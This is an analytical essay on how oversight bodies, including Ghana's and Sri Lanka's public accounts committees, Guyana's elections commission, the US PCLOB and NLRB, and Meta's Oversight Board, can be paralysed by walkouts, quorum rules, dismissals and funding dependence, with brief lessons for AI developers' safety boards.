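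In *Public Accounts Committees in Eastern and Southern Africa*, Pelizzo and Kinyondo found that committees in these two regions were more likely than those elsewhere to have an opposition chair, and were also more active. This is the most encouraging result for the Westminster practice, but the committees were also bigger and had more staff, and either could explain the extra activity. Pelizzo and Kinyondo also identified a lack of political will and limits on the committees' powers as weaknesses, so the more active committees were not necessarily more effective.

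The evidence has other problems. The 2005 and 2006 studies used the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies. Parliaments answered questions about their own committees and had reasons to rate them generously. The sample covered Asia, Australasia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but not Ghana or Guyana. Several of the 51 parliaments were state or provincial, and parliaments within one country tend to copy each other, so there were fewer than 51 independent cases.

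Cause and effect are also hard to separate. *Legislative oversight in public financial management*, a review of the research, cites a single cross-country study for the finding that effective committees are associated with good governance. Politicians in a well-governed country may simply be more willing to give the opposition the chair and then attend the meetings. A better test would compare the same committee before and after a change in who chairs it, counting the hearings held, reports published and recommendations carried out. Until somebody does this for a reasonable number of countries, the case for opposition chairs rests mainly on the argument about motives. That argument is good, but a chair may be unable to act on those motives.

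### Ghana: the majority leaves a hearing

Ghana's Public Accounts Committee has up to 25 members. Its chair comes from the largest party outside the government, and the senior member from the government's side is called the ranking member. On 25 March 2026 the committee was questioning officials about 3.46 billion cedis that the energy ministry had paid to three contractors. The hearing was part of a wider examination of about 68 billion cedis in government arrears.

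The sitting began at nine. The chair, Abena Osei Asare, said that a whip from the majority came in at around 11:15 and asked her to excuse the majority's members. They left, and she adjourned the hearing while the invited officials were still waiting to answer. Graphic Online's *PAC probe into GH¢3.46bn payments halted after majority walkout* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

The majority's chief whip, Rockson-Nelson Dafeamekpor, blamed a scheduling clash. He said the majority had decided the day before to suspend committee work until Friday because the full House had heavy business. He had also suggested that committees meet from eight to ten in the morning, before the House sat. In MyJoyOnline's report, he denied withdrawing anyone and said he had only asked for a brief suspension. Osei Asare called it an abuse of the majority's numbers. She told MyJoyOnline that the House had not started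 sitting when she reached the chamber, and that it then began with statements rather than urgent business.

The whip did not have enough members to cover both the committee and the chamber, so the majority kept them in the chamber. Adom Online's *PAC hearing halted over quorum as Chair seeks Speaker’s guidance* (2026) reports that minority members had repeatedly complained about low turnout there for government business. Dafeamekpor pointed out that the people who wanted committees to meet during House sittings were the same ones who might question the quorum in the House.

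It is also hard to see what the majority would have gained by burying the inquiry. The arrears dated from the end of 2024, when Osei Asare's party was in office, and the new government's finance ministry had presented the audit to parliament. But this does not explain why, if the majority did decide on 24 March to suspend committees, its members sat down at nine the next morning and left two hours later. The hearing also stopped while a deputy minister of the present government was answering questions. It is unclear from the reports whether the whip was protecting anyone or was just badly organised.

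The delay was short. MyJoyOnline (2026) reports that the committee rescheduled its hearings for 30 March to 2 April, during the parliamentary recess, when they would not clash with sittings of the House. The committee sat on 2 April, when Osei Asare gave the audit's results. Auditors had accepted 47.7 billion cedis of the claims, rejected 10.3 billion and asked for more evidence on 8.6 billion. Ghana MPs (2026) gives these sums in dollars, but the other reports give the arrears in cedis. The acting Speaker had given the committee three weeks from 10 March, so the last sessions came slightly after the deadline. He also told party leaders and committee chairs, who had failed to coordinate their timetables in March, to coordinate them better.

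Osei Asare was in the chair with a public timetable, an instruction from the acting Speaker and witnesses present, but she could not continue the hearing after the majority left. Accounts differ on which rule stopped her. Adom Online attributes the halt to the lack of a quorum, but she told the House that the committee could not continue without a ranking member. Breaking a quorum takes several absentees, while a rule requiring the ranking member would let one person end any hearing. In the 2023 text of the Standing Orders, Order 229, which sets up the committee, does not require the ranking member to be present (Parliament of Ghana, 2023).

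Order 229 gives the ranking member an unusual role, presiding in the chair's place when the committee considers matters from the chair's party's time in government. This deals with the conflict of interest that Guyana's ministers complained about, where former members of a government examine their own record. Ghanaian Times' *PAC commences second zonal public hearing in Kumasi* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Osei Asare handed over a hearing on the 2024 accounts to the ranking member, Samuel Atta Mills, because her party had been in power that year. It is unclear whether she had this rule in mind on 25 March, because Parliament of Ghana's *Institutions appear before PAC to respond to Government Outstanding Claims and Commitments* (2026) describes her as chairing a hearing on the same arrears three weeks earlier.

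The same Standing Orders include a procedure for replacing recused members, which Guyana's committee lacks. If a member of Ghana's privileges committee, which investigates misconduct, declares in writing that he or she cannot be impartial, the Speaker asks that member's party to send a substitute for that case. For the public accounts committee, Order 229 provides for replacing a conflicted chair but not other conflicted members.

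### Sri Lanka: the opposition resigns and the committee carries on

Sri Lanka's Committee on Public Enterprises (COPE) examines state-owned companies. In March 2024 its government majority gave the chair to Rohitha Abeygunawardena, a member of the ruling party. Eran Wickramaratne, an opposition member, resigned on 18 March and accused the government of using such appointments to cover up mismanagement and corruption. He contrasted the choice with an earlier government's practice between 2015 and 2019, according to Daily FT's *Eran quits CoPE in disgust over Rohitha’s appointment as Chair* (2024). Other members soon resigned too. One of them, Duminda Dissanayake, said the committee no longer had the transparency the public expected, according to Ada Derana's *Anura Kumara and Duminda Dissanayake also quit COPE* (2024).

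Eleven members announced that they were leaving, but Parliament recognises a resignation only when it receives written notice, and six had not yet sent one, according to News 1st's *COPE Parliament confirms five official resignations* (2024). The Leader's *SJB's decision on COPE* later counted all eleven as having resigned. On a committee whose quorum was a share of its filled seats, the lawfulness of a meeting could depend on whether departing members had sent written notice.

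In this case it made no difference, because COPE's quorum was only four. The Daily Mirror gives the committee 31 members, so 28 would have had to stay away to stop a meeting. It counts 19 on the government's side and 11 on the opposition's, which makes only 30, and The Leader names two opposition members who stayed after the eleven left. Some of those who resigned may have counted as government members, or one of the totals may be wrong. On any of these figures, the government had several times the four members it needed to meet alone.

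The committee met under its new chair within two weeks of his election. It questioned the State Plantation Corporation, which had made a profit in only four of its 27 years, and told it to prepare a corporate plan within two months and survey all its land, according to the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *The Committee on Public Enterprises (COPE) under the Chairmanship of Hon. Rohitha* (2024). This ordinary, useful work counts against the idea that a ruling-party chair would shut down scrutiny, but it is weak evidence about what he would do with a company whose failures embarrassed his colleagues.

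Parliament asked the opposition leader's office to fill the empty seats. The main opposition party, the Samagi Jana Balawegaya (SJB), refused to name anyone while Abeygunawardena remained chair. Rauff Hakeem, who leads a smaller party, decided to stay after discussing it with his colleagues. They thought at least one opposition member should be there so that the committee would not be made up only of government members.

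Hakeem's reasoning looks better than the SJB's if the aim was to examine state companies. One member cannot win a vote but can question witnesses and tell the public if the majority drops a subject. The members who resigned gave up those chances for publicity, which was all they could gain because the quorum was so low that their absence did not hinder the government. They may have judged that their presence made a compliant committee look respectable. That is a reasonable ground for leaving, but it works only if voters notice and care.

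In both Ghana and Sri Lanka, the governing side decided whether a committee hearing went ahead, although only Sri Lanka's committee had a chair from that side. Osei Asare, the opposition chair in Ghana, could not continue without the majority, while Abeygunawardena, the majority chair in Sri Lanka, could continue without the opposition.

### Guyana: an elections commission that nobody convenes

The Guyana Elections Commission has seven members and last met in September 2025. Its chair, the retired judge Claudette Singh, has not called a meeting since because of a dispute over who is entitled to the opposition's seats. The dispute seems to follow from that month's general election, in which WIN replaced APNU as the main opposition party. The previous opposition's nominees still held their seats on the commission.

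In November 2026 one of them, Vincent Alexander, publicly accused Singh of bringing the commission to a standstill. The commission replied that its staff were still registering voters, updating the electoral records and running offices in all ten regions. But it accepted that certain decisions could be taken only by the commissioners together, and that these had stalled (Chase, 2026, *Daily Operations Continue, Policy Decisions Stalled*). The stalled decisions include those on preparations for local elections, electoral reforms and senior staff appointments. APNU also lists biometric checks on voters, which it wants in place before the 2030 election.

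Nobody needed to boycott this body to stop it from meeting, because a chair who alone can convene the members can block every meeting by herself. If the quorum of this seven-member body were four, a boycott would require four members to stay away every time (7 − 4 + 1). The chair's refusal to call a meeting also leaves less of a record than a walkout, because there is no attendance list, failed count or adjourned session to report.

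The commission defends the refusal by saying that the constitution must settle who holds the seats. This argument has some merit. If Singh held meetings with the wrong members, a party that lost a vote could later ask a court to overturn the decision, which a commission that runs elections has particular reason to avoid. Nothing in the dispute suggests that she depends on either side, and she may prefer that the commission make no decisions rather than legally doubtful ones.

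The commission had acknowledged that settling the dispute would take legislative or constitutional reform. APNU replied, Cato of HGP Nightly News reports, that if so, the present commissioners lawfully keep their seats until the law changes, and Singh has no ground for refusing to meet them. It asked her to state the legal authority for suspending meetings, and called the suspension "a political decision, not a legal one". APNU has an interest in this conclusion, since a new arrangement could give the seats to WIN's nominees, but its argument does not depend on that interest. A member whose seat is disputed remains a member until somebody with authority decides otherwise, and the commission does not claim that anybody has.

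By not calling meetings, Singh has produced much the same result for Alexander as if she had ruled that he must leave, and she has done so for every other commissioner too, including those whose seats nobody disputes. When members objected to Edghill, Panday at least chose to carry on with the meeting, and his committee could meet again after the walkout. The elections commission, by contrast, cannot meet until its chair sends out a notice.

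The chair has meanwhile continued some of the commission's public work. Singh met diplomats from the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the European Union to discuss electoral matters, and Alexander complained that the commissioners had given her no mandate. The commission answered that the diplomats had asked for the meeting and that she didn't need permission from individual members. Even if that is right, her colleagues had no meeting at which to agree or disagree with what she told the diplomats.

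Alexander said the commission's internal mechanisms had failed and asked the courts or the National Assembly to step in. A court could decide who holds the seats, or whether Singh must call a meeting while the seats are in dispute. An order to call a meeting would be enough to get the commission working again. Leaving the matter to the Assembly would be riskier, because the governing party has a majority there and would be helping to decide which of its rivals gets seats on the body that runs elections.

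## The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board: a quorum lost through dismissals

A government can also stop an oversight board from meeting by removing its members. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews the US government's counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. It has five seats and a quorum of three. In January 2025 it had four members, and President Donald Trump dismissed three of them.

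The board's statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, gives it access to classified documents and lets it interview officials. It must report to Congress and the president at least twice a year. But it cannot stop a programme, and it must ask the attorney general to compel outsiders to hand over evidence, which the attorney general can refuse to do with reasons. Its influence depends on others using its reports. In 2015, for example, an appeals court agreed with the board that the government had misread the law behind the bulk collection of telephone records, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Surveillance continues whether or not the board reports on it, so the agencies under review lose nothing when the board cannot meet.

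### A board that moved out of the White House

Congress created the board in 2004 on the advice of the 9/11 Commission. It was originally part of the Executive Office of the President, and the president could dismiss its members at any time. The White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned over them. In July 2007 he told Congress that independent oversight was impossible while the White House treated members as its own staff.

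The next month Congress made the board an independent agency within the executive branch. The president still chooses the members, but all five now need the Senate's approval. They serve six-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. The chair works full-time and the others part-time, according to PCLOB's *History and Mission*. Congress also deleted the words saying that members served "at the pleasure of the President", but added no rule limiting when the president could dismiss them.

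The party limit applies to seats, not attendance, so three members of one party can meet without anyone from the other. Guyana's two-sided quorum would prevent this. Either the chair or a majority of members can call a meeting, so the chair cannot block meetings alone, as the chair of Guyana's elections commission has done.

### Three dismissals

On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, and asked them to resign within two days. Felten and LeBlanc, whom Trump had first nominated in 2018, refused and kept working until 27 January, when they found they could no longer use their official email accounts. That day the official confirmed all three dismissals without giving a reason. LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's decision, and the official replied that the email was the decision.

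This left only Beth Williams, a Republican. The district court's opinion mentions two seats that were already vacant, but the five-seat board had four members before the dismissals, so only one seat was vacant. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) also reports a single open seat, for a Republican.

With one seat vacant, the board could lose only one more member and still have a quorum. Franklin was due to leave on 29 January because her term had ended and the extra year that the statute allows was about to run out. Even without the dismissals, her departure two days later would have left the board with exactly three members, and the loss of any one of them would have ended its quorum.

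The board has also fallen below three members without a mass dismissal. Hendrix, of the website Tech Policy Press, quotes a speaker, apparently Williams, who recalled a time when the board had only two members, both Democrats. The statute sets no deadline for filling a seat, so a president can stop the board by letting terms end and leaving the seats empty.

### What one member and the staff could still do

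LeBlanc told Hendrix that the board could not conduct board-level business without a quorum. The government accepted that the board had lost its quorum but argued in court that a good deal of work could continue. It said the board could keep working on projects it had opened while it had a quorum, and its staff and individual members could publish reports.

Before their dismissal, LeBlanc and Felten were working on the board's next regular report to Congress, a study of facial recognition in airport security, and a review of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress had to decide by April 2026 whether to renew it, and the two men said the review was very unlikely to be ready by then without them. The government replied that the review would only update a long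 report less than two years old.

The government was right about the timing. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says that the staff published a comprehensive report shortly before the vote. The staff found that FBI searches for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that 98.5 per cent of them complied with the latest rules. The post also mentions two of the report's concerns, that FBI agents may now avoid proper searches and that border vetting may not have expanded as far as Congress intended. Both concerns are that the government is using its powers too little, which is an unusual worry for a privacy board. But the blogger supports the programme and may have chosen them for that reason.

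The staff therefore still reported findings to Congress after the board lost its quorum, but the board did not vote on them. The statute requires the board's regular reports to include the views of members who disagree with the majority, and a board with one member can have no dissenting members. New projects are also a problem, because the government's argument covered only those that the board had opened when it had a quorum, and fewer of these remain as the staff finish them.

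A 2018 amendment lets the board's serving members use the chair's power to appoint staff and set their pay when there is no chair, provided they all agree. On a natural reading, Williams could do this alone. The staff who wrote the Section 702 report may therefore have depended for their jobs on the one member the president had kept.

The dismissals may also affect people outside the United States. Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez warned in *Trump's Sacking of PCLOB Members Threatens Data Privacy* (2025) that a powerless board would endanger the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which allows personal data to flow from Europe to the United States.

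### The lawsuit

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. The court had to decide whether Congress had limited the president's power to dismiss them and, if so, whether the Constitution allowed that limit. The plaintiffs argued that the 2007 changes would make little sense if the president could still dismiss members at will. The government answered that when Congress wants to protect officials from dismissal, it says so clearly. It added that if the law's silence counted as protection, the president could not remove a member even for serious misconduct.

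In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed with the government about the wording. Under an 1897 Supreme Court precedent, a fixed term sets the longest time an official can serve but does not guarantee the full term. But the court found that the board's structure and function implied a limit on dismissal, and that the limit was constitutional. It declared both dismissals void and ordered that the president could remove LeBlanc only for cause.

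Six weeks later the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit suspended that order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The three judges wrote that courts had inferred protection from dismissal only for bodies that decide cases, whereas this board analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten had argued that their removal left the board without a quorum and unable to do what the law required. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard a similar argument about another agency and had let those dismissals stand while the case continued. The loss of a quorum was therefore not enough to get dismissed members reinstated, even temporarily.

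The Justice Department argued on appeal that Congress was unlikely to have limited dismissals in 2007 without saying so explicitly, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). The appeals court then put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports.

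That case was about Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had dismissed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the ruling will probably cover agencies that can sue, make binding rules or decide claims.

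The PCLOB can do none of these things, so its members may have a better constitutional argument than Slaughter had. But their statute, unlike hers, does not expressly protect them from dismissal, so they still have to persuade the judges that Congress protected them at all.

The appeals court heard the case on 17 November 2026. The dismissed members' lawyer again relied on the board's move out of the White House and the deleted clause, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that the judges also considered dismissals from a second small board.

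A court win for LeBlanc and Felten might not restore the quorum. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten could have stayed only until January 2026, so only LeBlanc could return. If Williams is still on the board and Trump has appointed nobody else, it would have two members. The April report came from the staff, which suggests that the board still had no quorum then.

### The case for presidential control

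The argument for the president is that voters elect him to run the executive branch and cannot fairly blame him for the work of officials he cannot dismiss. The D.C. Circuit held that wrongly protecting such officials from dismissal breaks the link between voters and the president they elected. James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, also regards limits on dismissal as unconstitutional, while Slaughter argued that independence lets boards decide on the facts and the merits, according to Texas Standard.

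The president's argument is stronger for the FTC, which uses government power against companies, than for a board that only reports on how others use that power. Voters can hold a president responsible for a secret surveillance programme only if somebody with access tells them what it does. A president who can dismiss the people with access has some control over what voters learn. This happened during Davis's time on the board, when the White House could dismiss every member and edited the board's first report.

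On the other hand, members of Congress can question intelligence agencies directly, and the president cannot dismiss them. Congress also had a clear chance in 2007 to limit the president's power to dismiss board members, and did not do so. The government has the better reading of the statute, even though the board members are more persuasive about how oversight should work.

### Decisions taken without a quorum

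The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which decides disputes between employers, workers and unions, also has five seats and a quorum of three. In late 2007 it had four members and was about to lose two. Before they left, the board delegated its powers to a group of three members. By law, two members were a quorum for such a group, so after the third left, the remaining two went on to decide almost 600 cases in about 27 months.

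A company that had lost two of those cases took them to the Supreme Court. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the court ruled five to four that the two members had lacked the power to decide them. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a group of three must keep three members. Two could act if the third was ill or had a conflict of interest, but not if the third seat was empty. Otherwise, a board could avoid its quorum of three indefinitely by delegating all its powers shortly before its members left.

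Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the four dissenters that the text allowed two members of a properly created group to act, and he thought Congress would have wanted the agency to keep working while it waited for appointments. His concern was reasonable, because the majority's reading lets a president and Senate shut down the agency by leaving its seats empty. But the dissenters' reading would have let two people use all the powers of a five-member board for years.

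The ruling gave anyone still contesting a two-member decision a strong reason to ask a court to set it aside. It did not automatically reopen all of the nearly 600 cases, and many parties had already settled or complied. The majority also said the ruling did not cast doubt on powers delegated to staff such as the regional directors.

This mattered again in January 2025, when Trump dismissed NLRB member Gwynne Wilcox and the board lost its quorum for almost a year. Regional offices continued to investigate complaints and hold union elections, but the board could not issue final decisions, according to National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026). Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) reports that the board, in its first published decision after regaining a quorum, said regional directors could keep using their delegated powers if it lost the quorum again.

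Wilcox also sued. *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (National Law Review, 2026) says that reinstating her after more than a year would have raised doubts about decisions the NLRB made without her, even with a quorum. The Supreme Court declined her case in October 2026, so no court had to resolve those doubts.

A labour board can decide a case again, but if a company's safety board approves a release without a lawful quorum, a later ruling may come too late to help.

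### Fixed quorums and quorums of serving members

The PCLOB and the NLRB both have a fixed quorum of three members. The table compares this rule, on a five-seat board, with one that sets the quorum at a majority of the members still serving.

| Members still serving | Needed under a fixed quorum of three | Needed under a majority of serving members |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
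| 2 | Cannot meet | 2 |
| 1 | Cannot meet | 1 |

Under the serving-member rule, Williams could have held a meeting alone in February 2025, opened investigations and issued reports in the board's name. The work would have continued, but the president would in effect have chosen who did it by deciding which members to keep. Readers of those reports might not have realised that only one person had approved them.

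For a company's safety board, the better quorum rule depends partly on what happens if the board doesn't act. Suppose a developer dismisses four of its five overseers and keeps one ally. If the developer needs the board's approval to release a model, a fixed quorum of three blocks the release until at least two seats are filled, but a quorum based on serving members lets the ally approve it alone. If the developer can release the model unless the board objects, neither rule helps much, because the ally is the only member left to object and a fixed quorum would prevent even that.

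The serving-member rule works better than a fixed quorum when seats are empty because of illness, resignations or slow appointments and the remaining members are independent. Two such members could still object to a release, but under a fixed quorum of three they could not meet. Neither rule works if every seat is empty. Blacksberg (2026) reports in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* that by July 2026 Trump had removed all the members of that commission, another bipartisan federal body.

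By custom, the NLRB overturns its own precedents only if three members vote to do so, which limits what a small majority can do. When the board regained its quorum in January 2026 with two Republicans and one Democrat, the Republicans could decide ordinary cases together, but according to National Law Review they were unlikely to overturn precedents until a third Republican joined them. A safety board could similarly require three votes to approve a release, however few members were serving. A company would do better to put this rule in the board's charter than to rely on custom, as the NLRB does.

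*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes that AI developers protect their internal safety teams from dismissal and pay for them from a separate fund. It bases this proposal on the FTC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Supreme Court has since ended the FTC's protection from dismissal but made an exception for the Federal Reserve (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

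The ruling concerned the president's constitutional powers, so it does not make Caputo's proposal any less useful to a company. A developer can still promise not to dismiss its overseers without good cause, but the charter should say so explicitly, since a six-year term did not protect LeBlanc. The charter should also set a deadline for filling vacancies, because even if Trump had dismissed nobody, the PCLOB would have fallen below three members by the end of January 2026 unless he had appointed someone new.

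## Meta's Oversight Board: reviewers funded by the company they review

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether Meta should restore posts it removed from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, or remove posts it left up. Meta cannot dismiss the board's members the way the US president dismissed members of the PCLOB, and most of the board's work does not require a full meeting that a bloc could boycott. But Meta is the board's only funder, appoints the trustees who manage its money, and decides whether to ask the board about Meta's policies. Meta also develops AI models, though the board judges only posts and the rules for them and has no power over model releases.

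### How the money reaches the board

Meta, under its old name of Facebook, put two legal entities between itself and the board. Money passes through them in this order:

1. Meta gives money to the Oversight Board Trust, which it set up in October 2019.
2. A corporate trustee, which must be a bank or trust company, holds and invests the money. Between three and six individual trustees, whom Meta appoints, oversee how the trust uses it.
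3. The trust owns a limited liability company (LLC), which employs the staff and pays the board's members under contract. The individual trustees automatically become managers of the LLC, alongside the board's co-chairs.
4. The board's members choose cases and decide them.

Facebook used a Delaware law that allows a trust to serve a purpose rather than hold property for particular people, as Business Law Today (2019) explains. This trust's purpose is to fund and protect independent review of content on "one or more online platforms". The Oversight Board's trust agreement (2025) makes the trust irrevocable, so Meta cannot cancel it or take its gifts back. For tax reasons, Meta can swap the trust's assets for others, but the trustees must first agree that they are worth the same. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations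 that protect free expression, which Meta and the trustees choose together.

Under this arrangement, Meta does not run the payroll. The Oversight Board's charter (2023) also forbids making members' pay depend on how they decide cases.

### Meta's power over the trustees

Meta says on its website that it "can't fire board members". The trustees can, but only for breaking the code of conduct, not for decisions about content. Meta, however, has considerable power over the trustees. Their first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can direct a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term or near the start of any term after the first. An amendment in December 2025 seems to have lengthened the window at the start from six months to twelve. If so, Meta can direct a trustee to resign during 18 of the 36 months of a later term.

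At other times, Meta can remove a trustee if anyone has formally accused them of gross negligence or certain other wrongdoing in a complaint to law enforcement in any country. The trust agreement does not require a finding that the complaint is true. Trustees receive $200,000 a year, before adjustment for inflation. Meta picks their chairperson, who receives $220,000 and decides tied votes.

The agreement protects against empty seats better than the PCLOB's statute does. A resignation that would leave fewer than three individual trustees takes effect only when a successor accepts the post. If Meta has not filled such a vacancy within 90 days, any serving trustee can ask a court to fill it. Meta therefore cannot shut down the trust by removing all the trustees, although it chooses their replacements.

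It would be hard for Meta to use the trustees against a particular board member. A board committee screens candidates and the full board votes on them before the trustees appoint or reject them. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in all, and renewal is automatic for those who have fulfilled their contracts. To remove a critic mid-term, Meta would need trustees willing to find a breach of the code.

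The LLC's individual managers need the consent of the individual trustees to remove a board member, but the same people hold both roles, which makes this safeguard weaker than it appears. They can also amend much of the code of conduct themselves. A board member's security therefore depends heavily on the integrity of up to six people whom Meta selected.

### Quorum and meetings

The Oversight Board's bylaws of June 2025 set the quorum at a majority of the total number of members, and a meeting without a quorum must adjourn. The board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026), so its quorum was 11 and ten absentees could stop a meeting. The total probably means members in office, because the bylaws let the board's size vary. If so, the quorum would fall as members left, unlike the PCLOB's fixed quorum of three. At the charter's minimum size of 11 members, the quorum would be six.

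Members cannot vote by proxy. They can abstain, except when deciding cases. A motion needs votes from more than half of the members present, so an abstention seems to have the same effect as a vote against it. If 11 members attend and split five to four in favor with two abstentions, the motion fails. The board can also act without a meeting if every member entitled to vote has had advance notice. The bylaws set no separate minimum turnout for decisions made this way, so a bloc could not be sure of preventing one by staying away.

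The lead co-chair or a majority of members can call a special meeting, normally with at least two days' notice if it is remote. So 11 of the 20 members could call one even if the lead co-chair refused, whereas Guyana's elections commissioners have to wait for their chair to call one.

The board has three to five co-chairs, who set the agenda. Meta chose the first co-chairs. The serving co-chairs and the board select new ones, and the LLC's managers accept or reject the choice within 15 days. Two-thirds of the other members can vote to remove a co-chair, if the managers approve. The managers can also remove a co-chair without the board, and the bylaws do not require them to give a reason. A removed co-chair remains an ordinary member, so the bylaws protect a member's seat better than a co-chair's position.

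The co-chairs are now managers of the LLC and help approve the board's budget. Under the Oversight Board's *Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2019), they could attend the managers' meetings but not vote, and any manager could make them leave. That agreement also set the managers' quorum as a majority of the individual managers plus a corporate manager, which was either the bank that served as corporate trustee or its appointee. The corporate manager could therefore block a meeting by staying away. The current trust agreement no longer includes a corporate manager.

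### Panels of five

Full meetings deal mainly with membership, committees, the annual report and the board's procedures. Panels of five members decide standard cases. The staff assign members at random, but at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects.

All five panellists must take part and vote. If one cannot attend, the board either finds another time or replaces that person, so a boycotter would usually lose the seat on the panel. At least 16 of the 20 members would have to stay away to leave the board with too few for a panel (20 − 5 + 1). The regional requirement is easier to exploit. The bylaws list seven regions, an average of just under three members each, so two or three people could hold up standard cases from one part of the world.

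Every member then sees the panel's draft decision. A majority of the whole board can send the case to a new panel, but if members do nothing, the decision stands. Two quicker procedures skip this step: expedited review for urgent cases, and summary decisions for cases where Meta has already admitted a mistake.

The table shows the numbers for a board of 20, assuming that two-thirds means two-thirds of all the members entitled to vote.

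| Decision | Votes needed | Absentees who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business at a meeting | 6, if only 11 attend | 10 |
| Changing the bylaws on the board's own work | 14 | 7 |
| Removing a member or co-chair by a board vote | 13 of the other 19 | 7 |
| Sending a panel's decision to a new panel | 11 | 10 |
| Deciding a standard case | 3 of a panel of 5 | 16 |

A boycott of the panels would mostly help Meta, because its own decision about a post stands until the board overturns it.

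### Conflicts that recusal cannot remove

Members must recuse themselves from a case if they, the board's director or the co-chairs identify a conflict of interest. The code of conduct's examples include a past or present job at Meta, a lawsuit against the company, and partisan public statements. Another member can take their place on the panel, so recusal does not threaten the decision, whereas it would on Guyana's Public Accounts Committee. But the board generally does not publish the names of members who recused themselves, so outsiders cannot check whether members step aside when they should.

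Recusal only works if some members have no conflict. Every member of this board is paid with money from Meta, so if that were a ground for recusal, nobody could hear a case. The trust cannot remove this shared dependence, but it is meant to make it less dangerous.

Meta also has a say over the trustees' own conflicts of interest. With Meta's consent, the trust agreement exempts trustees from legal rules that would otherwise restrict those with a conflict. Each trustee confirms to Meta every year that they have no conflicts except those Meta has accepted. Meta has a legitimate reason to stop trustees from enriching themselves with its gift. But it has the least reason to object to the conflicts that worry outsiders most, which are those that would make a trustee favour Meta.

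### Who can change the rules

The charter, the bylaws and the trust agreement each have their own amendment procedure.

| Text | Who can change it | Whose consent they need |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement | Individual trustees | Meta |
| Charter | Majority of the individual trustees | Meta and a majority of the board |
| Bylaws on the board | Two-thirds of the board | Individual managers, and Meta for changes to case review |
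| Bylaws on Meta's commitments | Meta | Individual managers, and two-thirds of the board if it would lose a power |
| Bylaws on users' appeals | Meta | Individual managers |
| Bylaws on the trust and LLC | Individual managers | Meta and the corporate trustee |

The board can therefore change its quorum without Meta's consent, but it needs that consent to change how it reviews cases. Under the bylaws, nobody may unreasonably withhold consent to an amendment, but the trust agreement, which prevails if the documents conflict, lets Meta attach any conditions it likes to its consent.

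Meta's promise to fund the trust is in the bylaws that set out Meta's own commitments. Meta could probably rewrite this promise with the managers' agreement but without a board vote, since a promise of money is not obviously one of the board's powers.

### What Meta has paid

Meta initially committed $130 million to the board and another $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that the board had received more than $280 million by spring 2026. The first two commitments add up to $280 million, so this figure may leave out much of the third.

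In 2026 Meta cut the board's funding significantly and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, according to sources quoted in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Meta also told members that it might stop paying after 2028, and the board's staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Engadget then reported that Meta had paid only half of its reduced contribution for 2028 while the two sides discussed the board's future. A Meta spokesperson pointed to reports that the company had committed to funding the board through 2028, and said that "nothing has changed".

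On 28 May the board announced additional money from Meta. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Paolo Carozza called it a "top-up" that would secure operations through 2028, but gave no amount. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, also reported that the sum was undisclosed. MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts it at $13 million. *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), a news brief citing Platformer, gives the same figure and adds that Meta may still stop paying after 2028.

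At the 2024 rate of $30 million a year, $13 million would last about five months. The payment also casts doubt on the spokesperson's reassurance, because a board with enough money to last through 2028 would not have needed a top-up. It is unclear whether the $13 million includes the half of the 2028 payment that Meta had not yet paid.

### What an irrevocable gift protects

If a company puts $60 million into an irrevocable trust for a board that costs $30 million a year, the members can offend the company for two years without it being able to take any of the money back. But the trustees will have to ask for more before the second year ends, so by then members may wonder how their next decision will affect the answer. The trust protects the board less as the board spends the money. The company could then punish the board without breaking any agreement by declining to pay again.

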